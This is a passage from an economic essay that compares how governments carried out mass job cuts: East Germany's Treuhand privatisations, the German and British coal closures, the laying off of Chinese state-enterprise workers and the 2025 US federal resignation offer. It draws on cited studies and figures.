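The Treuhand had to deal with more than 12,000 of these firms. It turned the old state combines into companies under western law and gave them supervisory boards, often chaired by West German managers. Each firm had to draw up a business plan and accounts in Deutschmarks. A committee of consultants graded the firms from 1 to 6, and a 6 meant they saw no future for the firm. The agency lent money to firms it thought it could sell, and it bargained with buyers over jobs and investment as well as price,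 so it sold some firms for a single mark. It closed the firms it could not sell. *The Treuhandanstalt*, an early study of the agency, describes the process as a gradual transfer of control from the centre to private owners, though it took only a few years.

*The Big Sell* (Mergele, Lubczyk and Hennicke, 2025) uses data on individual firms to check whether the Treuhand picked the right ones. The agency was not selling at random, since firms that were more productive at the start were more likely to find a buyer, sold for higher prices, were more often bought by West Germans and were more likely to exist twenty years later. This doesn't settle whether the agency moved too fast, because a productive firm had better chances under any owner and at any speed. Settling that would require knowing how the middling firms it closed would have done with three more years, which nobody can observe.

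Employment in East Germany fell from about 9.7 million in 1989 to 6.3 million in 1993. Registered unemployment reached only a little over a million, because government measures absorbed the rest. Under short-time work, the employment office paid part of the wages of people whose firms had cut their hours, in many cases to zero. About two million people were on short-time work at the peak in 1991. Public job schemes employed roughly 400,000 people in 1992 to clear industrial sites or run social services. More than 800,000 people had taken early retirement by 1993, many of them in their fifties. Others retrained, moved west or commuted there.

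The West paid for almost all of this. Net transfers to the East exceeded DM 100 billion a year, mostly for pensions, benefits and public services, and the Treuhand closed at the end of 1994 with a deficit of more than DM 200 billion. Low spending cannot explain why the East German collapse hurt so much. The money mostly supported people's incomes after their jobs had gone. In 1991, George Akerlof and other economists had proposed that the government subsidise East German wages instead, by an amount that would shrink as wages rose, so that more firms could survive long enough to become productive. The government did not adopt the idea.

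Protest began before the Treuhand had sold much. In 1990 about 480 potash miners went on hunger strike, and within days the East German government promised money to protect threatened mines and create new jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. German Miners Win*. Large demonstrations followed in the spring of 1991. On 1 April an assassin shot dead Detlev Rohwedder, the Treuhand's president, and the left-wing Red Army Faction claimed responsibility. His successor, Birgit Breuel, sped up the sales. The history published by the Bundesstiftung Aufarbeitung, a German foundation that studies the East German dictatorship, dates the start of mass privatisation to April 1991.

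The best-known protest took place in 1993 at Bischofferode, a potash mine in Thuringia. The Treuhand wanted to merge the East German potash company with its West German competitor, Kali + Salz, which meant layoffs. Miners occupied the plant on 7 April, according to German History in Documents and Images. *Germans on hunger strike to save mine* (Bridge, 1993) reported that by mid-July more than 40 of them were in the third week of a hunger strike. Thuringia offered to guarantee 700 permanent jobs, about as many as were at stake, but the miners refused, according to The Independent.

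That refusal suggests the dispute was about more than employment. Many of the miners believed that their mine was viable and that the western firm wanted to eliminate a competitor, and an offer of other work did not address those beliefs. They may also have doubted that the state could deliver 700 permanent jobs in a region where so many employers had just disappeared. The merger went ahead and the mine closed at the end of the year. The Los Angeles Times' *German Miners Tap Deep Vein of Workers' Anger* (1993) described the strikers as martyrs for easterners angry about closures and layoffs in general. *Trust we lost* reports that people who lost their jobs had lower trust up to 30 years after reunification.

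Regions dominated by one industry fared worst. East German lignite employed 133,500 miners before the cuts and 25,000 five years later, according to Eurofound. Brauers and colleagues describe Lusatia, the main lignite region, as still suffering from this rapid decline. Young people left, and new businesses often depended on outside support and closed when it ended.

### Does slower closure do less harm?

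In 1991 Heinz Horn, the chairman of Ruhrkohle, opposed a plan for faster subsidy cuts, calling it "the difference between a soft landing and an outright crash" (Los Angeles Times, 1991). German coal shed jobs at very different speeds over the sixty years, and the fast periods were not the painful ones, although the record seems at first to support Horn. The table below gives the average annual fall in employment as a percentage of the jobs that remained. The British row starts from the roughly 180,000 miners whom the National Coal Board employed just before the strike, because Hansard's figure of 139,000 for 1984 is lower than the number who went on strike.

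| Run-down | Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German hard coal, during the boom | 1957–1967 | 607,000 | 287,000 | 7% |
| German hard coal, under the 1997 agreement | 1996–2005 | 85,000 | 37,000 (planned) | 9% |
| German hard coal, final years | 2009–2018 | 27,300 | 4,100 | 19% |
| British deep mines | 1984–1994 | about 180,000 | 7,000 | 28% |
| East German lignite | five years from about 1990 | 133,500 | 25,000 | 28% |
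| All jobs in East Germany | 1989–1993 | 9.7 million | 6.3 million | 10% |

The largest German losses came in the first decade, at 32,000 jobs a year, when other employers wanted the miners. Britain had a similar experience in the 1960s. In its last nine years German hard coal shrank by 19% a year, about two thirds of the British rate, without a boom to create other jobs. The miners still avoided unemployment because they knew the closure date well in advance and had an income until their pensions began. It was also much easier to place or retire 2,600 people a year than the roughly 17,000 a year who left British deep mines. East German employment as a whole shrank more slowly in percentage terms than any of the three fastest coal run-downs, but every industry was cutting at once, so a laid-off machinist had no neighbouring factory to go to.

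The harm therefore seems to depend less on the speed of closure than on how many other jobs are within reach and how long people's incomes last. Slowing down helps when it brings job losses into line with hiring elsewhere or lets more people reach retirement. It does little for a 30-year-old in a region where nobody is hiring, unless someone uses the extra years to bring jobs there.

For a long time the Ruhr did not use them well. Coal and steel companies refused to sell land they no longer needed, because new employers might have competed for their skilled workers. Some firms settled outside the region instead. In its 1968 programme the state government set aside about DM 90 million to buy land itself, but it still spent much of its development money on coal and steel. This is the best evidence for faster closure. Its supporters argued that subsidies kept the old companies strong enough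 to block newcomers, and a company that expected to close within five years would have had more reason to sell.

The subsidies also did a poor job of protecting incomes for their size. In 2005 they came to €75,000 per miner, more than the average miner earned in a year. The government could have used the money to pay every miner his full wage to stay at home, although some of it would have gone on closing the pits, and the miners' union estimated in 1997 that tens of thousands of jobs at suppliers depended on the pits. Even so, a large part of the money went into digging coal that cost more than three times the world price. Eurofound's report made the same objection to the 1997 agreement, which provided more than DM 800,000 for each miner then employed. The report argued that wage subsidies for new jobs would have been a better use of the money, and raised the concern that shipbuilding, construction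 and East German lignite would ask for the same treatment.

After Britain closed its pits quickly, investment eventually arrived, but twenty years later it had not replaced the lost jobs, and many former miners had spent those years on sickness benefits. This is evidence against the view that quick closure frees land, money and workers for something better. The government had stopped paying for uneconomic pits, and nobody could use coal subsidies to keep newcomers out. But sudden closure can deter investors, just as delay can, because customers in a region that has just lost its main employer have less to spend and younger workers are leaving.

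Pace explains part of why Lusatia, in eastern Germany, came out worse than the Ruhr, in the west, though it is impossible to say how much. In the 1990s the same federal government subsidised hard coal in the west and let lignite in the east shrink by four fifths. But the Ruhr has more than five million people and several large cities, while Lusatia is rural and has about 1.1 million. Lusatia also lost most of its other industries in the same years.

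Estimates of workers' earnings do not settle the matter either. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) found that Germany's current exit from coal-fired power reduced annual earnings in the affected industries and districts by 8.6%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 80% to 90% loss that Rud and colleagues found for Britain, because it averages over whole groups of workers, including those who kept their jobs, while the British figure covers only people who left mining. If one worker in ten lost all their earnings and the others lost nothing, the group's average would fall by only 10%.

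The decisions of 2007 come closest to a model, because they combined a fixed end with support for individual miners. But a government should avoid the clause that would have let parliament decide in 2012 whether to keep a few mines open permanently. Weberink writes that because of it, RAG had to plan for survival and closure at the same time. Parliament removed the clause in 2011, after the European Union had made a final closure the condition for approving further aid. Until then, a school-leaver in the Ruhr could still reasonably hope for a career underground. Umweltbundesamt (2022), Germany's environment agency, concludes from the Ruhr and Lusatia that development policy has to start before the mines close, which is difficult while a government still hints that they may stay open.

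A government that has little time can still copy the early announcement and the guaranteed income, but the cost depends heavily on workers' ages. A 50-year-old German miner needed five years of support before his pension began, while a 30-year-old on the same terms would need 25. Supporting the younger worker for that long would be unaffordable, so he would need another job.

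## Carrying out the layoffs: China's state enterprises from 1997

Most of the workers China laid off were too young for Germany's approach of paying people an income until their pensions began. *Labour Market Insecurities in China* (Gu, 2003) reports that at the end of 1998 three quarters of them were 46 or younger, and 57% had no schooling beyond junior middle school. The government offered them a small allowance for up to three years. It told the enterprises laying them off to run the scheme and pay a third of its cost. Many of those enterprises were close to bankruptcy, which explains much of what went wrong.

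### Why enterprises could not simply dismiss people

Fewer than one in ten of China's state industrial enterprises ran at a loss in 1985, but almost half did in 1998. Their losses that year totalled 85 billion yuan, about two and a half times the sector's net profits. Newer firms outside the state sector were undercutting them. Banks kept lending to the larger state enterprises until the losses threatened the state-controlled financial system, according to *Economic restructuring and retirement in urban China* (Giles 2009).

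The enterprises also had too many workers. In a 1994 World Bank survey of 142 of them, 85% reported having at least 5% more staff than they needed, but only 17% reported a surplus above 30%. Chinese economists commonly estimated that a third of state-enterprise workers were surplus. That looks high compared with the survey answers, unless managers were understating the problem.

For decades the state had assigned people to enterprises for life. Enterprises could dismiss these "fixed employees" only for a criminal offence. People who joined from 1986 onwards signed contracts that could expire, but existing employees kept their fixed status. Managers gained the legal right to dismiss staff in 1992, and in November 1994 the labour ministry allowed enterprises in financial trouble to cut jobs if they compensated the workers.

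Few managers used these powers on fixed employees, because an enterprise was also a *danwei*, or work unit, which supplied housing, medical care and a pension. Asterisk describes people who were born in the danwei's clinic, went to its school and met their partners on dates it organised. Workers who left lost their claim to a pension they had earned through decades of low pay. In a survey of 812 laid-off workers in 20 cities, 74% of those who did not want to break with their enterprise gave the loss of pension and health insurance as their main reason.

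Under the form of layoff called *xiagang*, the enterprise stopped paying workers a wage but kept them in its pension and health schemes, and the government did not have to report a surge in unemployment. Officials complained that laid-off workers had an "aristocratic mentality" because so many turned down private jobs or took them without registering. Gu argues persuasively that these workers were being rational. Private employers offered little or no social insurance, so a laid-off machinist who formally joined one could be worse off even on a higher wage.

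### From the Party Congress to the factory

At the Communist Party's Fifteenth Congress in September 1997, party leader Jiang Zemin promoted two slogans, "cutting workers to increase efficiency" and "grasping the large while releasing the small". The second meant that the state would keep the biggest enterprises and let local governments sell, merge or close the rest. Jiang told the delegates that layoffs were "difficult to avoid". In December Zhu Rongji, a vice-premier who became premier three months later, repeated the order more bluntly. Hurst explains that managers who had been hiding layoffs for years could now report them as an achievement.

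Industrial ministries had already set national targets for job cuts in 1996 and 1997, including two million in engineering, 1.2 million in textiles and one million in mining. Enterprises then received the percentage quotas that Hurst describes. A ministry can easily enforce a quota by counting heads, but a quota does not reflect how many workers a particular factory can spare. As a result, healthy firms in Shanghai and Nanjing laid off workers they needed.

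Local officials had some room to adjust the layoffs. Hu, Opper and Wong (2006), in *Political economy of labor retrenchment*, studied which enterprises cut the most staff in the late 1990s. Those that performed worse cut more, as the policy intended. In traditional state enterprises, cuts were also related to the local government's finances and to how easily laid-off workers could find other jobs nearby. Neither factor mattered in enterprises that had become shareholding companies with some private owners. Local governments could apparently steer layoffs only in the firms they still fully controlled, and they were giving up full control of more firms every year.

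Layoffs at small enterprises followed a rougher procedure. Many dismissed nearly everyone and invited them to apply for their old jobs, often at lower pay and without benefits. Some workers had to pay a fee or a bribe to return. Hurst used internal documents to reconstruct the process at a machine-tool plant in a county town in Hubei province between the summer of 1996 and mid-1997. The plant became a private corporation and distributed shares among managers and workers, but workers had to pay to keep theirs. If they couldn't, their shares went to auction, where managers and better-off colleagues could buy them. By 2011 the firm was a commercial success with 40% of its 1996 workforce.

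Local governments ordered the closure of enterprises that could not be saved. In a "policy-determined closure", a court formally handled the bankruptcy, but government officials made up most of the liquidation team and told the judges what to decide. The remaining assets were supposed to go to the workers before the banks, but rarely did. China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy's *No Way Out* (2008) reports that 3,484 state enterprises with 6.67 million workers closed in this way between 1994 and 2004. Beijing published comprehensive rules on restructuring only in November 2003, six years after the congress. Until then, local officials and managers largely decided for themselves how to value an enterprise, who could buy it and what its workers would get.

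### The re-employment service centres

Shanghai invented the centres, opening one for its textile industry and another for makers of electrical instruments in July 1996. A mill with surplus workers applied to the textile centre. If the centre accepted the workers, each of them suspended their old labour contract and signed a new one with both the mill and the centre. The centre then took over the worker's social insurance and offered training and help finding a job. After three years, anyone still without work became officially unemployed.

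In June 1998 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, extended the model to the whole country. Shanghai's first centres had each served an entire industry, but the national rules required every enterprise with laid-off workers to set up its own. Some cities still pooled their centres, as Wuhan did for its textile trade. Elsewhere, each centre depended on the enterprise whose failure it was meant to protect workers from.

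Workers officially counted as *xiagang* if they met three conditions: they had started a permanent job before 1986 or held a contract that had not expired; their enterprise had let them go because of business difficulties without formally ending their employment; and they had not found other work. They had to join a centre to receive the allowance, which lasted two or three years, depending on the city. They could lose it sooner if they turned down two job offers.

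Each city set its own rate, a little above the local unemployment benefit. In Wuhan it was 280 yuan (about $34) a month in autumn 2000. The centre also paid the worker's contributions for pension, medical and unemployment insurance. These could be worth more to a 45-year-old in the long run than the cash.

The local government's budget, the enterprise and social sources, mainly the unemployment insurance funds, were each to provide a third of the money, according to the State Council's *China's Social Security and Its Policy* (2004). The central government promised to help places that could not afford their share. In 1998, the first year, government budgets provided 52%, enterprises 30% and social sources 18%.

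Enterprises therefore seem to have come close to paying their third, but the average is misleading. About 70% of the state workers laid off by the end of 1998 came from loss-making enterprises. *Labour Market Reform and the Plight of the Laid-off Proletariat* (Solinger, 2002) cites a report by the official trade union federation that some enterprises unable to pay their share did not tell workers about the scheme. Local governments short of money set quotas on how many people could enter. The funding figures don't reflect either practice, because centres needed no money for workers who never entered them.

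Some workers chose not to enter a centre because their time there was limited, and when it ended they would permanently lose their tie to the enterprise. The risk was reasonable in Shanghai, where other employers were hiring. In a city with no jobs, entering looked like agreeing to be dismissed, and some workers sued their enterprises for breaking a promise of permanent employment. A few enterprises avoided the deadline by giving a group of workers their posts back shortly before the group's time ran out and laying off the same number of others.

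The centres were the first of three layers of support, which the government called the "three guarantees". A worker whose allowance ended could claim unemployment insurance, for up to two years if the worker and the employer had contributed for more than ten years. The last layer was the minimum income guarantee, known as *dibao*. Each layer paid less than the one before. On paper, a long-serving worker could receive up to five years of support before depending on dibao.

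The centres were meant to be temporary. Guangdong, a rich southern province, began sending newly dismissed workers straight to the labour market in November 1999. From 2001 the rest of the country stopped opening new centres, and enterprises ended workers' contracts outright.

### Early retirement, dibao, tax breaks and universities

Early retirement was the most generous way to leave a state enterprise. The normal retirement age was 60 for men, 55 for women in managerial and professional posts and 50 for other women, and many enterprises retired people years earlier. Giles found that most early retirees within ten years of the normal age received their pensions, which usually exceeded the laid-off allowance and lasted for life. They could also take another job without losing any of their pension.

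"Internal retirement" was riskier for workers because it relied on the enterprise's promise to pay them a reduced pension until they qualified for a state pension. The policy had no formal legal basis, and if the enterprise failed, its retirees had to hope that the local social security office would take over the payments.

Dibao became a national programme for city residents in 1999. It topped up a household's income to a line that each city set. It started small because each city had to fund its own payments. Wuhan's line was 195 yuan a month per person in 2000, and only 0.5% of the city's non-farming residents received payments. By 2002 dibao reached about 20 million people nationwide, of whom 14 million were laid off or otherwise unemployed, according to *China's Old Working Class* (2022). The article argues that the government designed dibao to calm protesting workers rather than to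 lift them out of poverty. The low payments support this. In a 2007 study of 1,209 people in six cities, between 3% and 7% thought dibao covered their basic needs. A mother in the north-eastern city of Chaoyang told an interviewer that it did not even cover her rent of 180 yuan.

The tax breaks were poorly designed. A firm could have its income tax reduced or waived for three years if laid-off workers made up more than 60% of its staff. The trade union branch in Anhui province pointed out that a firm with that many laid-off workers would not break even, so it would have no income tax to save. Street traders were exempt if they sold less than 400 yuan of goods a month, but sales that low would leave them a profit of about 50 yuan. Other employers hired laid-off workers to get the tax break and fired them a few months later. Granting the tax break only after a worker had stayed for a year might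 have prevented this.

From 1999 the government also sharply increased university admissions, partly to keep young people from competing with laid-off workers for jobs. According to Asterisk, attendance rose by 600% in less than ten years, and the policy produced more graduates than employers wanted. But the government delayed millions of job searches when jobs were scarcest without telling anyone to stop working, and the students gained an education.

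### How many people lost their jobs

Published totals for the layoffs run from 28 million to more than 70 million.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | 1998–2003 | workers laid off by state-owned enterprises | 28.18 million |
| China Labour Bulletin and Rights & Democracy | 1998–2004 | workers laid off by state-owned enterprises | at least 30 million |
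| Lan and Zhu | late 1990s | workers displaced by privatisation | over 40 million |
| Researchers cited in *China's Old Working Class* | mainly 1995–2004 | workers laid off by state and collective enterprises | 50 million to over 70 million |
| World Bank, cited in *China's Old Working Class* | 1994–2006 | fall in state and urban collective employment | 73 million |

Much of the difference comes from collective enterprises, which local authorities usually ran much like state ones. According to Gu, state enterprises accounted for 68% of all laid-off workers at the end of 1998 and 70% a year later, and collectives accounted for most of the rest. If those shares held throughout, the official 28.18 million would imply about 41 million laid-off workers across all kinds of firms. That is close to Lan and Zhu's figure, although they may have calculated theirs differently.

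The World Bank's number is larger still because it measures the fall in employment instead of counting layoffs. It therefore includes people who retired at the normal age and workers who kept their jobs after a private owner bought the factory. Giles adds that some state firms may have kept employing people informally, which would exaggerate the fall. The official count is the most useful for judging how well the centres coped, since it covers the people they were supposed to serve. The broader totals are better for estimating how many people lost lifetime job security.

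### What reached the workers

The best independent evidence comes from a survey of households in five large cities at the end of 2001. Giles, Park and Cai (2006), in *How has Economic Restructuring Affected China's Urban Workers?*, used it to trace changes since 1996. Job losses were widespread and fell hardest on older workers and women. Public programmes covered only a limited share of those who lost work, most of whom lived mainly on help from other household members. Wage and pension arrears were modest, but health benefits fell sharply.

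Giles' later analysis of the same survey found that 18.5% of the working-age men interviewed and 26.4% of the women had lost a job involuntarily at least once. Older people were the most likely to receive public support, usually a pension. Large shares of the younger and middle-aged had none, and middle-aged women were much less likely to have support than men of the same age. A separate labour ministry survey of 66 cities in 2002 found that only 28% of people who described themselves as *xiagang* were receiving benefits. Some of the rest had already reached the three-year limit on benefits.

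The State Council, by contrast, said that everyone who registered with a centre received the allowance in full and on time. Part of the contradiction arises because this claim covers only people who registered. A trade union official in Wuhan told Solinger in 2000 that the city had about 400,000 people who were laid off, idle on the payroll or attached to enterprises that had stopped producing. Only 76,000 of them, or 19%, had a place in a centre.

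But some registered workers went unpaid too. A former shoe-factory worker told Solinger that he had signed a contract with a centre a year and a half earlier and had since received no money, training or job offer. Hardly any of the about 50 laid-off people she interviewed who were working on Wuhan's streets were getting the full allowance, though she acknowledges that street workers were probably worse off than most. A union survey of nearly 2,500 workers across ten cities in the same province found that 36% received the allowance, though the survey dates from around the time the national centres opened.

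Administrative mistakes could leave laid-off workers without benefits or pensions. In 2001 a cotton company in Liaoning told 34 workers at a state warehouse to take severance or internal retirement. The company was not their employer, and the warehouse was legally a public institution, so the rules for restructuring enterprises did not apply to it. The local authorities therefore refused to issue redundancy papers. Without the papers, the workers could not claim unemployment benefit or dibao, and the warehouse then refused to honour their pensions.

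Theft made all of this worse. Officials estimated that 80 to 100 billion yuan in state assets went missing each year during restructuring, and China's auditor-general mainly blamed embezzlement by managers and officials. That was at least five times the 15.9 billion yuan that the government said it and its partners had raised for laid-off workers' allowances in 1998. Recovering the assets would not have filled every gap immediately, because land and machinery had to be sold before the money could be used for allowances. But many workers knew roughly who had taken the assets. At the Tieshu textile factory in Hubei, managers had pressed workers to buy company shares. After the bankruptcy, the liquidators offered to repay 27% of the shares' original cost.

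State enterprises still owed workers money after the programme ended. In June 2006, enterprises being restructured or closed in 11 provinces and cities owed 2.05 billion yuan in wages and 700 million yuan in compensation, according to the vice-chairman of the trade union federation. He said that where restructuring or closure was complete, a quarter of the laid-off workers had no social security of any kind.

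### What absorbed the shock

Urban poverty rose less than might be expected given these failures. Giles estimates the national urban poverty rate at 5.1% in 2002, although other researchers using higher poverty lines find several times as many poor people. He credits the combination of fast economic growth and the partial safety net with limiting the rise.

Private employers grew quickly but hired only a fraction of the workers laid off by state enterprises. The export factories of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, mostly wanted young migrants from the countryside. Many older workers instead took informal jobs such as street trading, cleaning or driving. *The Informalization of the Chinese Labor Market* (Park and Cai, 2007) found that by 2005, 10% of urban workers were registered as self-employed and another 36% did not appear in any official record. Many of that 36% were migrants, so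 the figure does not show how many laid-off workers made a living from informal work.

Families filled much of the gap, mainly through the wages or pensions of others in the household. Only 2% of laid-off workers in the five-city survey named relatives outside the household as their main support. Relying on household income worked badly when a husband and wife belonged to the same danwei (work unit), because they could both lose their jobs at once.

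Housing probably helped as much as any of the formal programmes. Enterprises sold flats to their tenants at deep discounts, and sales sped up in 1998, as the layoffs peaked. A family that owned its home could survive on a very small income. But the policy also made it hard for people to leave declining cities, because owners often could not legally resell and a flat elsewhere cost the full market price. Fewer than 1% of the laid-off residents in the five-city survey had moved to their city after losing their jobs. In the Ruhr, by contrast, the mining company moved men between pits.

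The immobility did the most harm in the north-east. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, 80% of companies had stopped producing by the late 1990s. At the end of 1998, Liaoning province had more than a million laid-off workers, equal to 11.7% of its employment. This was the highest share in the country, followed by those of neighbouring Heilongjiang and Jilin. In five north-eastern cities whose mines or oilfields had run out, urban poverty approached 17% in 2002.

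These rankings seem to conflict with Hurst's view that more of the layoffs took place in coastal cities such as Shanghai and Nanjing than in any other region, but Gu's provincial figures count only people who were still laid off at the end of the year. Shanghai laid off more than a million workers between 1992 and 1996, but most of them soon moved into other work, so the year-end figures include few of them. The coastal cities also had the tax revenue to fund their centres. Local governments and local enterprises were asked for two thirds of the money, so the scheme was bound to be weakest in the places that needed it most.

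### Coal and steel in 2016

Layoffs in state enterprises slowed from about 2005 and nearly stopped after the 2008 financial crisis, when Beijing directed large amounts of credit to state firms. The firms used much of it to build mines and steelworks that the country turned out not to need. In early 2016 the government announced that it would cut steelmaking capacity by 150 million tonnes and coal capacity by 500 million over three to five years. It expected the cuts to eliminate 1.3 million coal jobs and 500,000 steel jobs, about 15% of the two industries' workforce, according to *Here's Why China Laying Off 1.8 Million Workers Is Actually Good News* (Nie and Cianciolo, 2016).

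This time the central government set aside money at the start. It provided $15.3 billion to move and retrain workers, or about $8,500 for each job it planned to cut, so failing enterprises no longer had to find a third of the cost themselves. The fund might not have covered many more workers. Reuters reported that the cuts could eventually affect five or six million workers and cost up to $23 billion, or less than $5,000 each. The announcement also gave no firm timetable. Nie and Cianciolo saw this as useful flexibility because Beijing could watch how people reacted, but it meant miners could not plan ahead as German miners could after 2007.

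The fund was for people who lost their jobs, but Longmay, a state coal company in Heilongjiang, had also fallen behind on wages for miners who were still formally employed. In March 2016 the province's governor said publicly that Longmay's underground miners had not missed any pay. Thousands of people marched through the mining city of Shuangyashan to contradict him, and within days he admitted that he had been wrong.

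## Deciding who leaves and what they are paid

The Chinese government told its state enterprises how many people to lay off and mostly left managers to decide which ones. In January 2025, the US government instead let workers choose, offering most of its civilian employees about eight months' pay to resign. The method matters because people who volunteer usually have another job or a pension in view, while people whom managers pick often have neither.

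In *Public Sector Downsizing*, an introduction to research in the World Bank's economics journal, Rama (1999) sets out the decisions in order. A government should first identify the workers it does not need, then predict what they would lose by leaving, design the payments, check that the savings justify them, and deal separately with towns that have only one employer. If it offers payments before identifying the surplus posts, it will pay people to leave jobs it then has to refill.

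### Choosing who goes

Attrition is the gentlest way to cut staff, and it can be faster than expected. In 2025, 172,527 people retired or resigned from 22 large US agencies without taking the special offer, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. That was 7.6% of the agencies' staff at the end of 2024, though the threat of layoffs probably pushed some of them out. But vacancies appear at random, so a tax office can lose its auditors and keep its surplus clerks. Attrition also shifts the loss onto people looking for a first job.

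An employer that retires its oldest workers, as the German coal industry did, loses much of its experience at once. The opposite rule, last in, first out, protects long-serving staff and is hard for managers to abuse because anyone can check a starting date. But recent recruits earn less, so the employer has to dismiss more of them to save the same amount. To save $10 million a year, it would have to cut 200 people on $50,000, compared with 125 people on $80,000.

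US agencies came close to this rule in February 2025, when they fired staff still in their probationary period, who had little legal protection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency, fired more than 7,300 and tried to reinstate them in May, but 60% did not return or left through the resignation offer, according to MeriTalk's *IRS staff exodus threatens severe risks, GAO says*.

Managers who select workers one by one can keep the best people and cut the least useful posts. They can also favour their friends, and in China some workers had to pay bribes to get their own jobs back. Fair selection needs written criteria and a right of appeal, which take time. Closing a whole site avoids choosing between individuals and makes sense where the work itself has gone, as in an exhausted mine. But good and bad workers then lose their jobs together, and they all start looking for work in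 the same place at the same time.

Asking for volunteers avoids most of these disputes. Nobody is forced to leave, so workers have less reason to protest or sue. But the workers who accept may not be the ones the employer wants to lose.

### Why the most employable people volunteer

Suppose an office offers $40,000 to anyone who resigns. An engineer with a good job waiting would lose only $5,000 by leaving, and a colleague would lose $35,000, so both accept. A clerk whose skills are worth little elsewhere would lose $120,000, so he stays. The office has paid $80,000 to two people who would together have left for about half that. It has also lost the engineer, and it still employs the clerk, whose post it may have most wanted to cut.

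An employer can't see what each person could earn elsewhere, so if it offers everyone the same terms for leaving voluntarily, it attracts the people with the best prospects. Economists call this adverse selection. Some of those people would have left that year without a payment. If the employer still needs to cut jobs afterwards, the compulsory layoffs fall on people with worse prospects, who have the most to lose.

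The damage from voluntary departures depends on whether the workers other employers want are also the most useful where they are. A clerk who knows an old records system may be hard to replace but have no prospects elsewhere. When the most useful workers are also the most sought after, an employer can protect itself by excluding critical posts from the offer and keeping the right to refuse applications. It can also base each payment on how much it expects the worker to lose by leaving, given their age, schooling and length of service. This costs less than paying everyone enough to persuade the clerk to leave, but it pays the least to workers with the best prospects elsewhere, who may reasonably see that as a penalty for being good at their jobs.

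### The American resignation offer of 2025

On 28 January 2025 federal employees received an email offering to keep them on full pay until 30 September if they resigned (Congressional Research Service, *Deferred Resignation or “Fork in the Road”*, 2025). Most who accepted did not have to work in the meantime. Roughly 75,000 people, 3% of the civilian workforce, accepted the first offer. Reason (2025) estimated that this would save nearer $10 billion a year than the roughly $100 billion Elon Musk had predicted. Some agencies made a second offer that spring. The federal Office of Personnel Management eventually counted 139,928 participants (*Last Year’s Workforce Reductions Were Real*).

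The 22 agencies in GAO's report had approved about 144,000 people to leave under the programme by mid-2025, but only about 129,000 did so that year. Some of the others changed their minds, turned out to be ineligible or left by another route, and agencies cancelled some approvals because they could not spare the person. Formal layoffs made up only 6,331 of the 377,722 departures from these agencies.

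Nobody knows exactly what the offer cost, because OPM publishes the dates people left the payroll but not the dates they stopped working. Pasternak's *Trump’s $11 Billion Resignation Program*, a 2026 report for the campaign group Public Citizen, estimates $11.1 billion if nearly everyone stopped working in April or May, and $15.1 billion if nearly everyone stopped in February. Both estimates multiply the months of leave by each agency's average salary and add 38% for benefits. Senate Democrats put the cost at nearly $15 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Deferred Resignation Plan Cost $15 Billion, Democrats Say*. MeriTalk reported that the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit, estimated only $4.5 billion. That looks too low, because it would cover less than three months' pay and benefits per person, and three quarters of the participants left the payroll in September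 and most of the others later.

WTOP's *You took the Trump administration’s ‘Fork in the Road’ offer. Now what?* (2025) gives the offer's cost as nearly $15 billion and its promised saving as about $28 billion a year, so the savings would cover the cost in about six months. But $28 billion would mean saving $200,000 per participant. In Pasternak's data, salaries at the agencies that lost the most people averaged about $100,000, or $138,000 with benefits. That puts the saving at about $19 billion a year, or $16 billion if agencies replaced 15% of the leavers. On his range of costs, the savings would then cover the cost in eight to eleven months. If a third of the remaining leavers would have gone within the year anyway, it would take between a year and a year and a half.

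These sums leave out the cost of work that went undone. Pasternak cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale that cutting IRS staff by 22% would lose the government $197.7 billion over ten years, mostly in unpaid tax. That is almost $20 billion a year, as much as the entire resignation programme saves on pay, although many IRS employees left outside the programme. By January 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its revenue agents, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

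The IRS had recognised the problem five months earlier. It dropped its layoff plans, as Government Executive's *IRS is canceling its layoff plans* (2025) reported, and invited some people to withdraw their resignations. It told them that the cuts had left "a potential gap in mission critical expertise", according to The Tax Adviser's *IRS seeks to fill ‘critical vacancies’ as workforce declines 25%*.

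Across the government, the Partnership matched 20,557 employees who left with someone hired into the same occupation in the same part of the same agency by June 2026. The new hires were on average 1.4 pay grades below those who left, according to Government Executive's *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (2026). OPM objects that one occupational category can cover hundreds of different jobs, so the count probably overstates replacement, and that even if every match were a true replacement, 85% of the reductions were real. The second point is sound, since the federal workforce was still 258,108 smaller in September 2026 than in January 2025, according to OPM's *Workforce Changes*.

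The timing is harder to defend. MeriTalk reports that between February and August 2025 agencies hired 8,642 people into matching jobs before the experienced staff had left. This suggests that agencies accepted resignations without checking which posts they needed. The count excludes people who left and came back, because GAO could not count them. But Pasternak lists ten agencies that took back people who had resigned or been fired.

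It is less clear whether the offer attracted the best staff. GAO found that 57% of those who left OPM itself between December 2024 and March 2026 had served for at least 11 years, and that 41% of its staff under 30 left. Long service may be a better sign of an approaching pension than of ability. A proper test would compare the past performance ratings of people who accepted the offer with those of colleagues who had the same offer and stayed.

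The buyout offer held up better in court than the dismissals of probationary staff. Unions challenged the offer and a judge temporarily blocked it, but the court later lifted the order, according to JURIST's *US nonprofit reports government spent over $11B to buyout federal workers* (2026). The offer went ahead even though Congress had never authorised it, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* notes. Two district courts ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate the probationary staff. Higher courts suspended those orders, but in September 2025 one of the district courts ruled that OPM had no authority to direct the firings, and the government appealed. That November, Congress cancelled the formal layoffs that agencies had begun since 1 October and blocked new ones until the end of January.

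### What a lost job costs over a career

To judge whether eight months' pay is generous, a government needs to know what people lose. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men aged 50 or under who had worked at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and left when it shrank by 30% or more. They compared their earnings with those of similar men who stayed in their jobs that year and for the next two, allowing for each man's usual earnings and age. In the first year, men who lost jobs in an expansion earned 25% less than they otherwise would have, and after ten years or more they still earned about 10% less. For those who lost jobs in a recession, the gap was 39% at first and 15% to 20% later.

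They then added up the gaps over 20 years, discounting each year's gap by 5% a year because money received later is worth less:

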